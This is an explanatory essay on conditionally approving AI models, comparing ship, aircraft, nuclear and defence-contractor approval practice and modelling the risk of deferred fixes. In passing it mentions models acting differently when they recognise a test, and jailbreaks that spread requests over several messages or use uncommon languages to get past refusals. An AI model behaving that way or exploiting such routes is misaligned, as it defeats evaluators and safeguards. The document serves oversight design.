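# Conditional approval of AI systems: interim mitigations, deferred fixes and trustworthy evidence

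## What a conditional approval is

A conditional approval is permission to operate or release a system despite a known defect, valid only while stated conditions hold. For example, suppose a surveyor from a classification society, which certifies the hulls and machinery of merchant ships, finds that corrosion has thinned a plate in a cargo ship's hull. The surveyor could withhold the ship's certificate until a yard replaces the plate. If the thinned area is small and the nearest dry dock is a week's sailing away, the surveyor may instead accept a reinforcing plate over it and let the ship stay in service on condition that a yard replaces the thinned steel by a set date.

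The reinforcing plate is an interim mitigation, a temporary measure that lowers the risk from a defect without removing the defect. The new steel is the permanent fix, which removes the defect and so ends the need for the interim mitigation. When the yard has finished, a surveyor examines the work and removes the condition from the ship's record. This is closure, the inspector's decision, based on stated evidence, that the applicant has met a condition. The applicant is the party seeking approval (here the shipowner; for an AI system, its developer). The inspector is the outside party whose judgement the approval depends on, such as a regulator, certification body, auditor or evaluator. The ship sails with a weak plate until closure, and the amount of use during that time, whether counted in voyages, flight hours or user sessions, is the exposure.

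Conditional approval works only for defects that somebody has found. If the inspector misses a defect, nobody mitigates it or sets a date for fixing it, and the approval looks the same as it would if the defect did not exist. The inspector's ability to see defects therefore matters as much as how well the inspector writes the condition.

### Refusal, exemption and equivalent safety

Suppose an aviation rule requires a passenger exit of a certain width, and the exit on a new aircraft is narrower. The regulator can refuse to certify the aircraft until the manufacturer widens the exit. It can grant an exemption, which waives the rule for this aircraft, perhaps because it will carry only freight and two pilots. Or, if the manufacturer shows that a second exit nearby gets everyone out just as quickly, the regulator finds an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the design meets the rule's purpose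 by other means. After an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety, the exit stays narrow permanently and the manufacturer has no further obligation.

Under a conditional approval, the manufacturer must still fit the wider exit by an agreed date. Until then, the aircraft may fly under restrictions, for example with fewer passengers than it has seats for, and the inspector knowingly accepts less safety than the rule requires. In practice, conditional approvals can be hard to distinguish from exemptions, because regulators attach conditions and expiry dates to exemptions too. The useful test is whether somebody is still required to fix the problem.

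### Where engineers use the form

Classification societies call the ship's outstanding repair a "condition of class". If the repair isn't done by its due date, the ship can lose its class, which insurers and port authorities rely on.

Aviation regulators issue airworthiness directives, binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft already in service. When the manufacturer has not finished designing the final remedy, the US regulator labels the directive "interim action". The regulator orders measures operators can take at once, such as repeated inspections, and may issue a second directive when the remedy is ready.

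Britain's nuclear regulator can give a reactor design an interim acceptance, with a list of issues that the vendor must resolve before full acceptance. No one is exposed to the risk at that stage because the reactor has not been built, so this deferral is much easier to defend than the ship's.

For each information system, US federal agencies keep a "plan of action and milestones" that lists known security weaknesses, with a planned remedy and completion date for each. An official may authorise the system to run while items on the list remain open.

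In a closely related arrangement, a drug regulator may approve a medicine on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company completes a trial to confirm the benefit. The company must still provide evidence, and that evidence may show that the drug should never have reached the market.

Inspectors use these forms because refusal can also do harm. A ship held in port delivers nothing, and a hospital that switches off a records system with a security flaw may harm more patients than the flaw would. Many defects can also be contained for a time. If the inspector understands how a defect causes harm, a limit on use or an extra check can keep the risk low while engineers work on a fix, and a short wait keeps exposure small. But a defect that nobody understands is hard to contain, and the inspector can only predict whether the applicant will work diligently enough to keep the wait short.

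The usual objection to conditional approval is that it lets unfinished products through. Once the product is in service, the applicant is earning revenue and has less reason to hurry. The inspector, who could easily have refused approval earlier, would now have to take away something people use. Applicants who expect leniency may also submit their work earlier and less complete. The objection is strongest when the deadline is flexible or nobody checks the fix. It is weaker when an inspector can and does enforce the condition, though users still carry a risk they did not choose until the fix is made.

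### The AI terms

An AI model's behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer writes, so a developer who finds a fault usually cannot fix it by correcting a single line of code. The usual remedy is more training, which may also change how the model behaves in other situations. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and the checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the one the developer releases.

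An evaluation is a test of a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The results may not carry over to ordinary use, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. An evaluation may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, treats the abilities found in any one attempt as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

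A safeguard is a measure that stops a model's abilities or faults from causing harm. OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. The first group includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and restricting access to trusted people. The second includes human and automated oversight of the model's actions, and system designs that deny it the permissions needed to do damage. Most of these are like the ship's reinforcing plate because they contain the ability or fault without removing it. Training that reliably gave the model sound values would be closer to new steel, but OpenAI lists such alignment as a claim that a developer would have to support with evidence.

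Safeguards also change as a model moves towards public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model, and protection against misuse when outsiders do.

Two kinds of document report on all this, system cards and safety cases. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. It often includes evaluation results, though NPR found that it can give little detail on how the developer reached them. Published assessments may also have information redacted at the developer's request. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might start from the claim that a model cannot give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, then set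 out the supporting test results, the assumptions, and the conditions under which the claim holds. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in those industries is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

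### Who signs off an AI system

As of late 2026, developers mostly approve their own models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, reports that internal teams typically carry out both stages of a risk assessment. They first test whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they judge whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outside assessors can repeat the tests, criticise the methods or try their own, but in the Forum's view their work complements the internal process and does not replace it.

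OpenAI's written procedure is a detailed example of conditional approval. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" threshold for abilities that open an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

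Before release, staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study. For a model over a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other safeguards or "alternative deployment conditions". OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

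Those alternative conditions are the closest the procedure comes to a conditional approval, because they let the group propose limits under which it would accept a release. But none of the group's three options includes a deadline for fixing the underlying problem or an outsider to decide whether it has been fixed.

The board committee is furthest removed from the engineers. OpenAI (2024) initially named four directors to lead it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked it to make recommendations to the full board. Altman later left the committee, which can now delay a launch together with the board. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* records that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model, and would continue to receive technical assessments of later models and reports on monitoring after release. The committee is a real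 check on management, though it is still part of the company seeking approval.

The applicant also writes the standard. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI can also revise the framework itself. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so as its model Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

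Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI went on to prepare a release with stronger safeguards. The case resembles a conditional approval because there is a known hazard and measures to contain it, but the hazard is an ability that defenders of computer systems want to use. No permanent fix is due, so the safeguards have to last as long as the model does.

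Outside evaluators have an advisory role. OpenAI undertakes to bring them in when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Some now work as embedded evaluators, inside an AI company and with access to some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that OpenAI had signed up four organisations, with access that can include checkpoints. The US government also tests some models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give early versions to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Early access does not by itself give an evaluator the power to stop a model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies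 "have all the bargaining power" over the terms on which evaluators work.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt to give outsiders a regular role is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

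Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company deals with any problem.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor, and is responsible for seeing that the company remedies what they find.

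The accord follows a sequence familiar to engineers, of finding, report and remedy, but it includes no approval. The outside assessor reports to a committee of the company's own board and issues no permission that it could withhold or make conditional. The accord also names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

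The deadlines were set later, after administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carried the resulting White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have the independent board committees meet by then to review compliance, a looser promise than the others. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The deadlines apply to setting up the oversight. If an auditor finds a defect in February, the company will still decide for itself whether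 to keep the model in use while its engineers work on a fix.

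## How a condition is written and which defects may be deferred

An auditor who lets a company keep a defective system in use has to write down what the company must do in return. The text needs to be precise because the two sides may reread it months later, when they disagree about whether the company has complied. A usable condition includes the finding, the interim mitigation, the permanent fix, the owner, the deadline, the evidence needed for closure, and what happens if the company fails to comply.

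### The parts of a condition

The inspector records in the finding what is wrong, where it is, and how they know. For the cargo ship with the thinned hull plate, the surveyor records the plate's position, its measured thickness and the thickness the rules require. If the surveyor writes only "corrosion in the forward hold", the owner can replace whichever plate is easiest to reach and claim to have complied. The finding should also identify the version of the product, because the applicant may change it while the condition is open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011), for example, has an annex listing the design documents the regulator assessed, with their dates and revision numbers.

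The applicant carries out the interim mitigation from the first day of the approval. It should be something an inspector can check, such as a maximum cargo weight or a weekly inspection, because nobody can check "extra care". If the inspector leaves the mitigation out of the condition, users carry the whole risk until the fix arrives, so leaving it out is acceptable only when there are no users yet.

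Inspectors usually do better to specify what the permanent fix must achieve than how to achieve it, because the applicant knows the design and remains responsible for it. A condition that names no permanent fix turns into an exemption. A reinforcing plate on a ship's hull, for example, stays in place, the crew get used to it, and after a few years nobody remembers that it was temporary.

The owner is the person on the applicant's side who is responsible for the work, and should control the money and staff needed to do it. Without an owner, the design office and the maintenance department can each assume the other is dealing with the problem.

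A deadline can be a date or an event. A date applies whether or not the applicant is ready. An event, such as "before the ship next carries a full load", stops the risk from growing while the defect remains, but it puts no pressure on an applicant who is content with things as they are. Without a deadline, the defect is only an item of routine maintenance. US defence contractors keep one list with deadlines and one without for their computer systems. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) explains that an "operational plan of action" has no timeline, whereas a contractor must complete a "plan of action and milestones" within 180 days.

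Before the applicant starts work, the inspector should settle what evidence will close the condition. Otherwise the applicant can choose which test results to send, and the two sides only start arguing over whether those results are good enough as the deadline arrives. By then the applicant has already spent money on the work, and the inspector is under the most pressure to agree.

The condition also needs a consequence if it isn't met by the deadline. Without one, the deadline isn't binding, and even binding deadlines often slip. The most reliable consequence is for the approval to expire automatically, because the inspector then doesn't have to win a new argument for withdrawing a product that people depend on.

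A well-written condition can still cover a defect that the inspector should never have accepted. Britain's nuclear regulator has judged case by case which defects can wait, and the US defence department has used a scoring rule.

### Britain's reactor assessments

Generic Design Assessment is a voluntary review in which British regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it on a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which covers safety and security, began the first round in 2007 with four designs. Two dropped out, leaving the EPR, from EDF and Areva, and the AP1000, from Westinghouse. World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) reported that the process had a mid-2011 deadline, mainly for energy security, and that about halfway through it became clear that some technical issues would have to wait. They were therefore deferred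 partly because of the deadline and partly for engineering reasons.

On 14 December 2011 the regulator issued Interim Design Acceptance Confirmations for the EPR and AP1000 reactors. The EPR's certificate had 31 unresolved issues attached, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) had 51. Each issue has a title and a reference number. The EPR list includes the safety case for the spent fuel pool and an item on the control and instrumentation systems called "Absence of Adequate C&I Architecture". The AP1000 list includes a new type of steel and concrete wall and the conversion of mechanical equipment to metric sizes. Both include the lessons of the Fukushima accident earlier that year. The totals are a poor guide to which design was safer. Kevin Allars, the official in charge, warned against comparing them because the issues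 differed in size, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process*.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) records that the regulator's test for deferring a problem was whether it was "significant, but resolvable". The designer had to resolve any such issue before safety-related construction could begin on the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor. The regulator left less urgent matters, which it called "assessment findings", for the future operator to resolve during detailed design, construction or commissioning. Many of them depended on the site, the operator's choices or details that only an equipment supplier could provide. The AP1000 eventually had 708 assessment findings, so the numbered issues were a small part of what the regulator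 deferred.

The designer had to submit a resolution plan for every issue. The regulator reviewed drafts and asked for changes until it found the plan credible, which required persuasive arguments that the proposed work would resolve the issue in good time. Inspectors considered the scope of the work, the documents the designer would deliver, the timetable, the methods, and the effect on the rest of the submission. In July 2011, Nuclear Engineering International reported, only 46 of the AP1000's 51 issues had a credible plan. By December, the regulator believed, based on the plans, that Westinghouse could resolve all 51 issues.

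The interim certificates were valid for ten years but did not permit anyone to build. The regulator said it would not consent to safety-related construction on the nuclear island until the designer had resolved every issue and received a final certificate. Even then, an operator would need a site licence and a separate consent to start construction. This made two parts of the condition easy, because no running reactor needed an interim mitigation and nobody could build a reactor whose designer had failed to resolve its issues.

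EDF and Areva received their final certificate on 13 December 2012, one day less than a year after the interim one. They had submitted about 450 documents and answered 165 formal technical questions. When some delivery dates moved, the regulator published the new schedules beside the old ones so that outsiders could see the delays.

The AP1000 took five years and three months. World Nuclear News' *Update issued on UK GDA progress* reported that Westinghouse would not start on its issues until it had funding for the work. Westinghouse resumed in August 2014. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017) shows that it closed the first issue in October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017.

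Both designers seem to have set their pace by their customers' plans. The company planning to build EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset worked closely with EDF and Areva during the closing year. Westinghouse resumed work around the time another company, NuGen, announced plans for three AP1000s in Cumbria. The long pause did the public no harm, but if the reactors had already been selling electricity, a condition without a deadline would have let their owner keep running them for five years with 51 issues open.

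Before the regulator closed an EPR issue, its staff had to confirm in writing that EDF and Areva had submitted everything they had agreed to provide, answered all technical queries and identified all the necessary modifications. Staff also had to confirm that the regulator had reviewed the submissions and that the response was adequate. A review panel then challenged the case for closure and made the final decision. The regulator closed the EPR issues before it had finished the full assessment reports, some of which it expected to publish only in March 2013, after the final certificate. It tightened the procedure for the AP1000, formally closing each issue only after it had approved the assessment report.

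The regulator's deadlines for assessment findings were less successful, because an event works as a deadline only if it is a real step in the applicant's plans. At the end of the EPR review, the regulator prescribed 17 points during construction by which operators had to resolve the findings, but the operators' own schedule had only four such points. The regulator later called the arrangement unhelpful, and now leaves it to operators to propose dates as part of their construction schedule.

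The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) still allows the regulator to issue an interim certificate if it is largely satisfied with a design and the designer has credible plans, with timescales, for resolving what remains. If the shortfall is unacceptable, the designer gets no certificate. The regulator now expects to need a period for resolving issues only "by exception", and warns that a long pause can make the work harder because the design and the standards may change in the meantime.

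That guidance is due for replacement. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the British regulators promise a single framework by spring 2027, with one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable. The document does not mention an interim certificate. The regulators also plan stricter entry requirements so that designers start the assessment with a stable design and complete documents, which should leave fewer issues to defer.

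### The US defence department's scoring rule

The US defence department requires many of its contractors to prove that they protect sensitive but unclassified information. Its scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels, and a contractor may need a particular level to win a contract. Level 2 has 110 security requirements. The assessor starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement.

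The rule on deferral is section 170.21 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. At Level 1, which covers the most basic protections, a contractor may defer nothing. At Level 2, it can receive conditional status if it passes three tests:

- Its score divided by the number of requirements is at least 0.8, which means a score of 88 or more.
- Every requirement it has not met is worth one point. The exception is encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation, which costs three.
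- It already meets six requirements that no contractor may defer, whatever their points.

Be Structured, an IT company, lists the six, which cover connections to outside systems, control of information that the contractor makes public, escorting visitors, logs of physical access, management of physical access, and the system security plan, which describes the computer systems under assessment. The assessor cannot complete an assessment without an up-to-date plan, according to the scoring section in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

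Suppose a contractor encrypts its sensitive files with software that has no federal validation, and also fails 15 one-point requirements, none of them among the six. The assessor subtracts 3 and 15 from 110, which leaves 92, or about 0.84 of the total, so the contractor gets conditional status. It could fail four more one-point requirements and still score 88, the minimum, but a fifth would lower its score to 87 and make it ineligible.

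Suppose the same contractor does not encrypt the files at all. The deduction for encryption rises from 3 to 5, and the score falls from 92 to 90. The score is still above the minimum, but the contractor does not get conditional status because it cannot defer a five-point requirement. Another contractor that meets every requirement except the one to escort visitors scores 109 and is also refused. The minimum score limits how many small gaps a contractor can have, and the other two tests exclude contractors with serious gaps.

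Exostar, which sells compliance services to contractors, says each entry in the plan must include the requirement, the person responsible, the planned actions, start and completion dates, milestones, actions taken so far, and the current status. This gives the condition an owner and a deadline but no interim mitigation. The omission is tolerable if the deferred gaps are minor. However, the points assigned to a gap are the same for every contractor, and a gap that is minor in most companies may be serious in one. Several small gaps can also combine to give an attacker a way in, which a total score would not reveal.

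Conditional status lasts at most 180 days, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The department can award a contract during that time, so the information may be at risk until the contractor closes the gaps. McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's summary, notes that the contractor must complete every item and undergo a closing assessment by the deadline. Snodgrass (2025) explains in *CMMC Update* that a contractor that assessed itself the first time also does its own closing assessment and posts the result to a government database. Such a contractor therefore decides for itself whether it has met the condition. If the contractor does not close the plan in time, its conditional status lapses automatically, and it can no longer use that status to win contracts.

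The department is introducing the scheme in four phases over three years, under the plan in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The phase that began in November 2026 requires certification by an outside assessor more often at Level 2. A contractor that received conditional status in mid-November has until May 2027 to close its plan, so it is too early to judge how well the deadline works in this phase.

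### An invented AI example

A scoring rule is predictable, and applicants cannot easily bargain over its result. But it requires agreement on how much each defect matters, which AI evaluators do not have. For now they have to judge each defect individually, as the nuclear regulator did, although they could also adopt a short list of defects that no developer may defer.

In this invented case, a developer is about to release a general-purpose AI model to the public through its app and an interface for other companies' software. An outside evaluator finds that, in one hazardous subject, the model refuses direct requests for dangerous help but sometimes answers when a user spreads the request over several messages or writes in a less common language.

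The evaluator must first decide whether this defect can wait. The developer has corrected similar faults with further training, so a fix is plausible. The developer also has a separate filter that can block conversations on the subject, and the evaluator has tested it with the requests that got past the model's refusals. The evaluator would refuse to defer the defect if the filter had failed that test, or if the developer would not provide the records needed to check that the filter keeps working. The evaluator accepts a release on the condition below.

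| Part | What the condition requires |
|---|---|
| Finding | The evaluator identifies the checkpoint and the settings used in the test, describes the two ways around the refusals, and attaches the requests, the number of attempts and the failures. |
| Interim mitigation | From the first day, the filter screens every request and answer on the subject, in the app and in the interface for other companies. Staff review a sample of conversations each day, and the evaluator can see the results. |
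| Permanent fix | The model itself refuses dangerous requests on the subject at an agreed rate with the filter switched off, and still answers ordinary questions in neighbouring subjects. The developer chooses the method. |
| Owner | A named executive who controls both the training work and the release schedule. |
| Deadline | Ninety days after release, or before the developer gives the model new tools or opens a new way to use it, whichever comes first. |
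| Evidence for closure | The evaluator runs new tests, which the developer has not seen, on the exact checkpoint that the developer will release. The evaluator then records a decision in writing. |
| On failure | Permission to offer the model ends on the deadline and the developer returns users to its previous model. The same happens at once if the filter stops working and the developer cannot restore it within a day. |

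The ninety-day limit is a placeholder, since the right limit depends on how many people use the model and how often the filter misses something. The agreed refusal rate is harder to set. No training method makes a model refuse every dangerous request however it is worded, so the two sides have to decide before the work starts how many failures they will accept. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to argue at the deadline that whatever rate it has achieved is enough.

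The condition also requires testing on ordinary questions, because a developer could meet the refusal target by training the model to refuse almost anything that mentions the subject. Chemistry students would then lose a useful tool, and the developer would soon face pressure to loosen the refusals again.

The failure clause is practical only if the developer keeps its previous model running, which costs money. It also depends on the developer's consent, since the evaluator cannot order a model's withdrawal. A developer could strengthen the clause by writing it into a contract with the evaluator, or by publishing it before release so that customers would know if it ignored the clause.

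The same defect could not be deferred if the developer planned to publish the model's weights (its numerical settings). Anyone could then run a copy without the filter, and the developer could not recall those copies when the ninety days ran out.

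## How long a known defect may be tolerated

The ninety-day deadline in the invented AI condition was a placeholder. To choose a better one, the evaluator needs to estimate how much harm the defect will do before the developer fixes it:

*expected harm while waiting = rate of harm per unit of use × use per day × share the interim mitigation fails to stop × days to the fix*

The rate of harm is how often the defect would cause harm without any mitigation, for example once in a million conversations. Use per day is the number of conversations, flight hours or voyages in a day, and multiplying it by the days to the fix gives the exposure. The share of harm that the mitigation fails to stop runs from 0, for a perfect mitigation, to 1, for a useless one. The days to the fix run until the permanent fix reaches users, which may be well after the engineers finish it. The result is an average over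 many similar cases, so the harm in any one case may be higher or lower.

Suppose people hold a million conversations a day with the model in the example, and one of them would be a serious misuse without the filter. If the filter stops 95 per cent of these misuses and the fix takes 60 days, the expected number of serious misuses before the fix is 1 × 0.05 × 60, or 3. The table shows how this number changes if the developer is late or the filter is weaker than the evaluator believed.

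| | Fix after 60 days | Fix after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 95 per cent | 3 | 6 |
| Filter stops 80 per cent | 12 | 24 |

Misjudging the mitigation can therefore do more harm than missing a deadline. A filter that stops 80 per cent of misuses lets through four times as many as one that stops 95 per cent. With the better filter, the developer would have to deliver the fix 180 days late to do the same damage. A weak filter is also harder to notice than a missed deadline, because it looks like a strong one until somebody tests it.

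The evaluator can also calculate a deadline from a limit on harm. If the limit is 3 serious misuses, the developer has 60 days with the better filter and 15 with the weaker one. But the formula does not determine what the limit should be. Aviation regulators have had to choose one, because they regularly let aircraft fly with defects that could cause a crash.

### Europe's reaction times

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides guidance in GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) on whether a proposed correction is sufficient. It covers defects whose risk an inspection or operating limit cannot immediately remove. An engineer estimates how often the defect would cause a catastrophe, and a table gives the average time within which operators should correct the affected aircraft. Three of its rows are below, with the product of rate and time added.

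| Estimated catastrophes per flight hour | Average reaction time | Rate × time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 hours (15 months) | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours (6 months) | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 hours (3 weeks) | 0.00015 |

A defect that is ten times as dangerous may be left unfixed for only a tenth as long, so each aircraft runs about the same risk of a catastrophe while awaiting the fix, roughly 1 in 6,700.

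*Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a presentation from the Spanish quality association AEC, aims to hold the extra risk from known defects to a small fraction of the total risk over an aircraft's life. For example, an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours in its life, with a target of no more than one catastrophe from technical causes in 10 million hours, has a lifetime risk of 0.006. If known defects may add a quarter to that, and the aircraft has ten such defects in its life, each defect may add up to 0.00015.

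The budget assumes that serious defects are rare. An aircraft with forty of them would use four times the extra allowance. The budget also assumes, as AEC points out, that the failure rate stays constant. But a cracked wing becomes more likely to fail with every flight, so the last month of waiting is more dangerous than the first.

The table also limits the risk for each aircraft separately. If 1,000 aircraft have the same defect and each uses its full budget, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet is 0.15, which is far from negligible.

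### The US method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the risk to the whole fleet as well as to the individual passenger. It uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it introduced in 2011 for defects in large aircraft already in service. Before that, its engineers relied mainly on judgement, according to its draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The details below come from the draft revision of FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) announced.

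For a fault that is equally likely at any age, the engineer multiplies these inputs:

- how often the fault occurs per flight hour
- the exposure, which is flight hours per aircraft per day × number of aircraft × days
- the probability that the fault leads to an accident
- the share of people on board who die in that type of accident, based on past accidents
- the number of people on board when the aircraft is full

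The result is the fleet risk, measured in expected deaths. For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out the last input and counts "weighted events" instead. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Without this adjustment, defects in small aircraft would look minor only because few people can die in each crash.

Individual risk is the chance per flight hour that a person on board will die because of the defect. The FAA needs this second measure because a small fleet can have a low total risk even if each flight is very dangerous. Suppose five small aircraft each fly two hours a day for 30 days, and everyone on board has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying per flight hour. The fleet risk is only 0.006 weighted events, but the aircraft are too dangerous for anyone to fly in.

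The engineer calculates both measures twice. The uncorrected risk is the risk if the FAA orders nothing and the defect stays in the fleet until the aircraft retire, and it helps determine whether the defect is a safety issue. The control-programme risk covers only the time until operators have made the correction, and it helps determine whether that time is acceptable.

| Measure | Guideline value |
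|---|---|
| Uncorrected fleet risk | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events |
| Uncorrected individual risk | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Fleet risk during the programme | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events, if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident |
| Individual risk during the programme | Above 1 in 1 million per flight hour, consider urgent action; above 1 in 100,000, no commercial passenger flights for any length of time |

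The stricter fleet value applies to situations like the one the FAA faced in 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. None of the values is binding, but a review board has to agree before a programme can exceed the guideline. The FAA treats the risk during the programme as a maximum and expects operators to correct the defect as soon as reasonably practical, even if the calculation would allow more time.

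If there is an interim mitigation, the engineer recalculates the risk with it in place, and the lower risk gives the manufacturer longer to finish the permanent fix. This adjustment corresponds to the third term of the waiting-risk formula and has the same weakness, because overrating the mitigation also makes the deadline too long.

### The FAA's worked example

The handbook applies the method to an invented 74-seat airliner. A capacitor in the passenger entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, once burning through its metal case. The engineer judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine in ten such fires would crash the aircraft. The chance that a short circuit causes a crash is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10, or 0.005. In past crashes of this type, 68 per cent of the people on board died.

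If nobody corrects the defect, the aircraft will keep flying with it for another 33 years. The uncorrected fleet risk is 0.03 weighted events, above the guideline of 0.02, so the FAA has reason to order a correction. The manufacturer needs a year to supply new circuit boards, and airlines then have two years to fit them. Since airlines will fit the boards throughout those two years, the engineer adds half of that period to the supply year, giving an average wait of two years. The risk during the programme is 0.003, well below the guideline.

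The result depends heavily on the figure of one fire in 20 burn-throughs, which is a judgement. The draft handbook is inconsistent about this figure. Its worksheet for the same example lists one in four, which would raise the risk during the programme to 0.015, close to the limit. The worksheet also lists 400 days as the time the fleet would take to reach the guideline, but at the current fleet size its inputs give about 4,800 days with one fire in 20, or about 960 with one in four.

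Anyone can check the draft that contains these mistakes, but few outsiders see the calculations for a real defect. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the earlier version, found no documented process for independent review of the results and no guidance on when to add the risks from several defects in the same type of aircraft. An AI developer with five open conditions could exploit the same gap by keeping each one within its own limit while the total risk grew.

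### What changes with AI

Aviation engineers can count failures because people notice a crash, and usually notice smoke from a cabin panel. But someone who gets dangerous instructions from an AI model has every reason to keep quiet, and a filter cannot record an attempt it failed to detect. The developer therefore has the least information about successful misuse, which matters most for the estimate.

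Under an FAA rule, engineers estimate the failure rate for a fault that nobody has yet seen by dividing 0.693 by the total hours flown. At that rate, there would have been an even chance of seeing no failures. If a model has had 10 million conversations without a serious misuse, the same rule gives about 7 misuses per 100 million conversations, or about 4 in 60 days at a million conversations a day. The estimate is usable only if the developer would have found out about a serious misuse.

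Tests provide another estimate. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals to help with hacking. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Neither figure is the share in the waiting-risk formula, because OpenAI chose the test requests, whereas attackers choose their own and can keep trying. OpenAI also has further safeguards behind the refusals, including classifiers (programs that detect suspect requests) and stricter treatment of accounts it considers higher risk.

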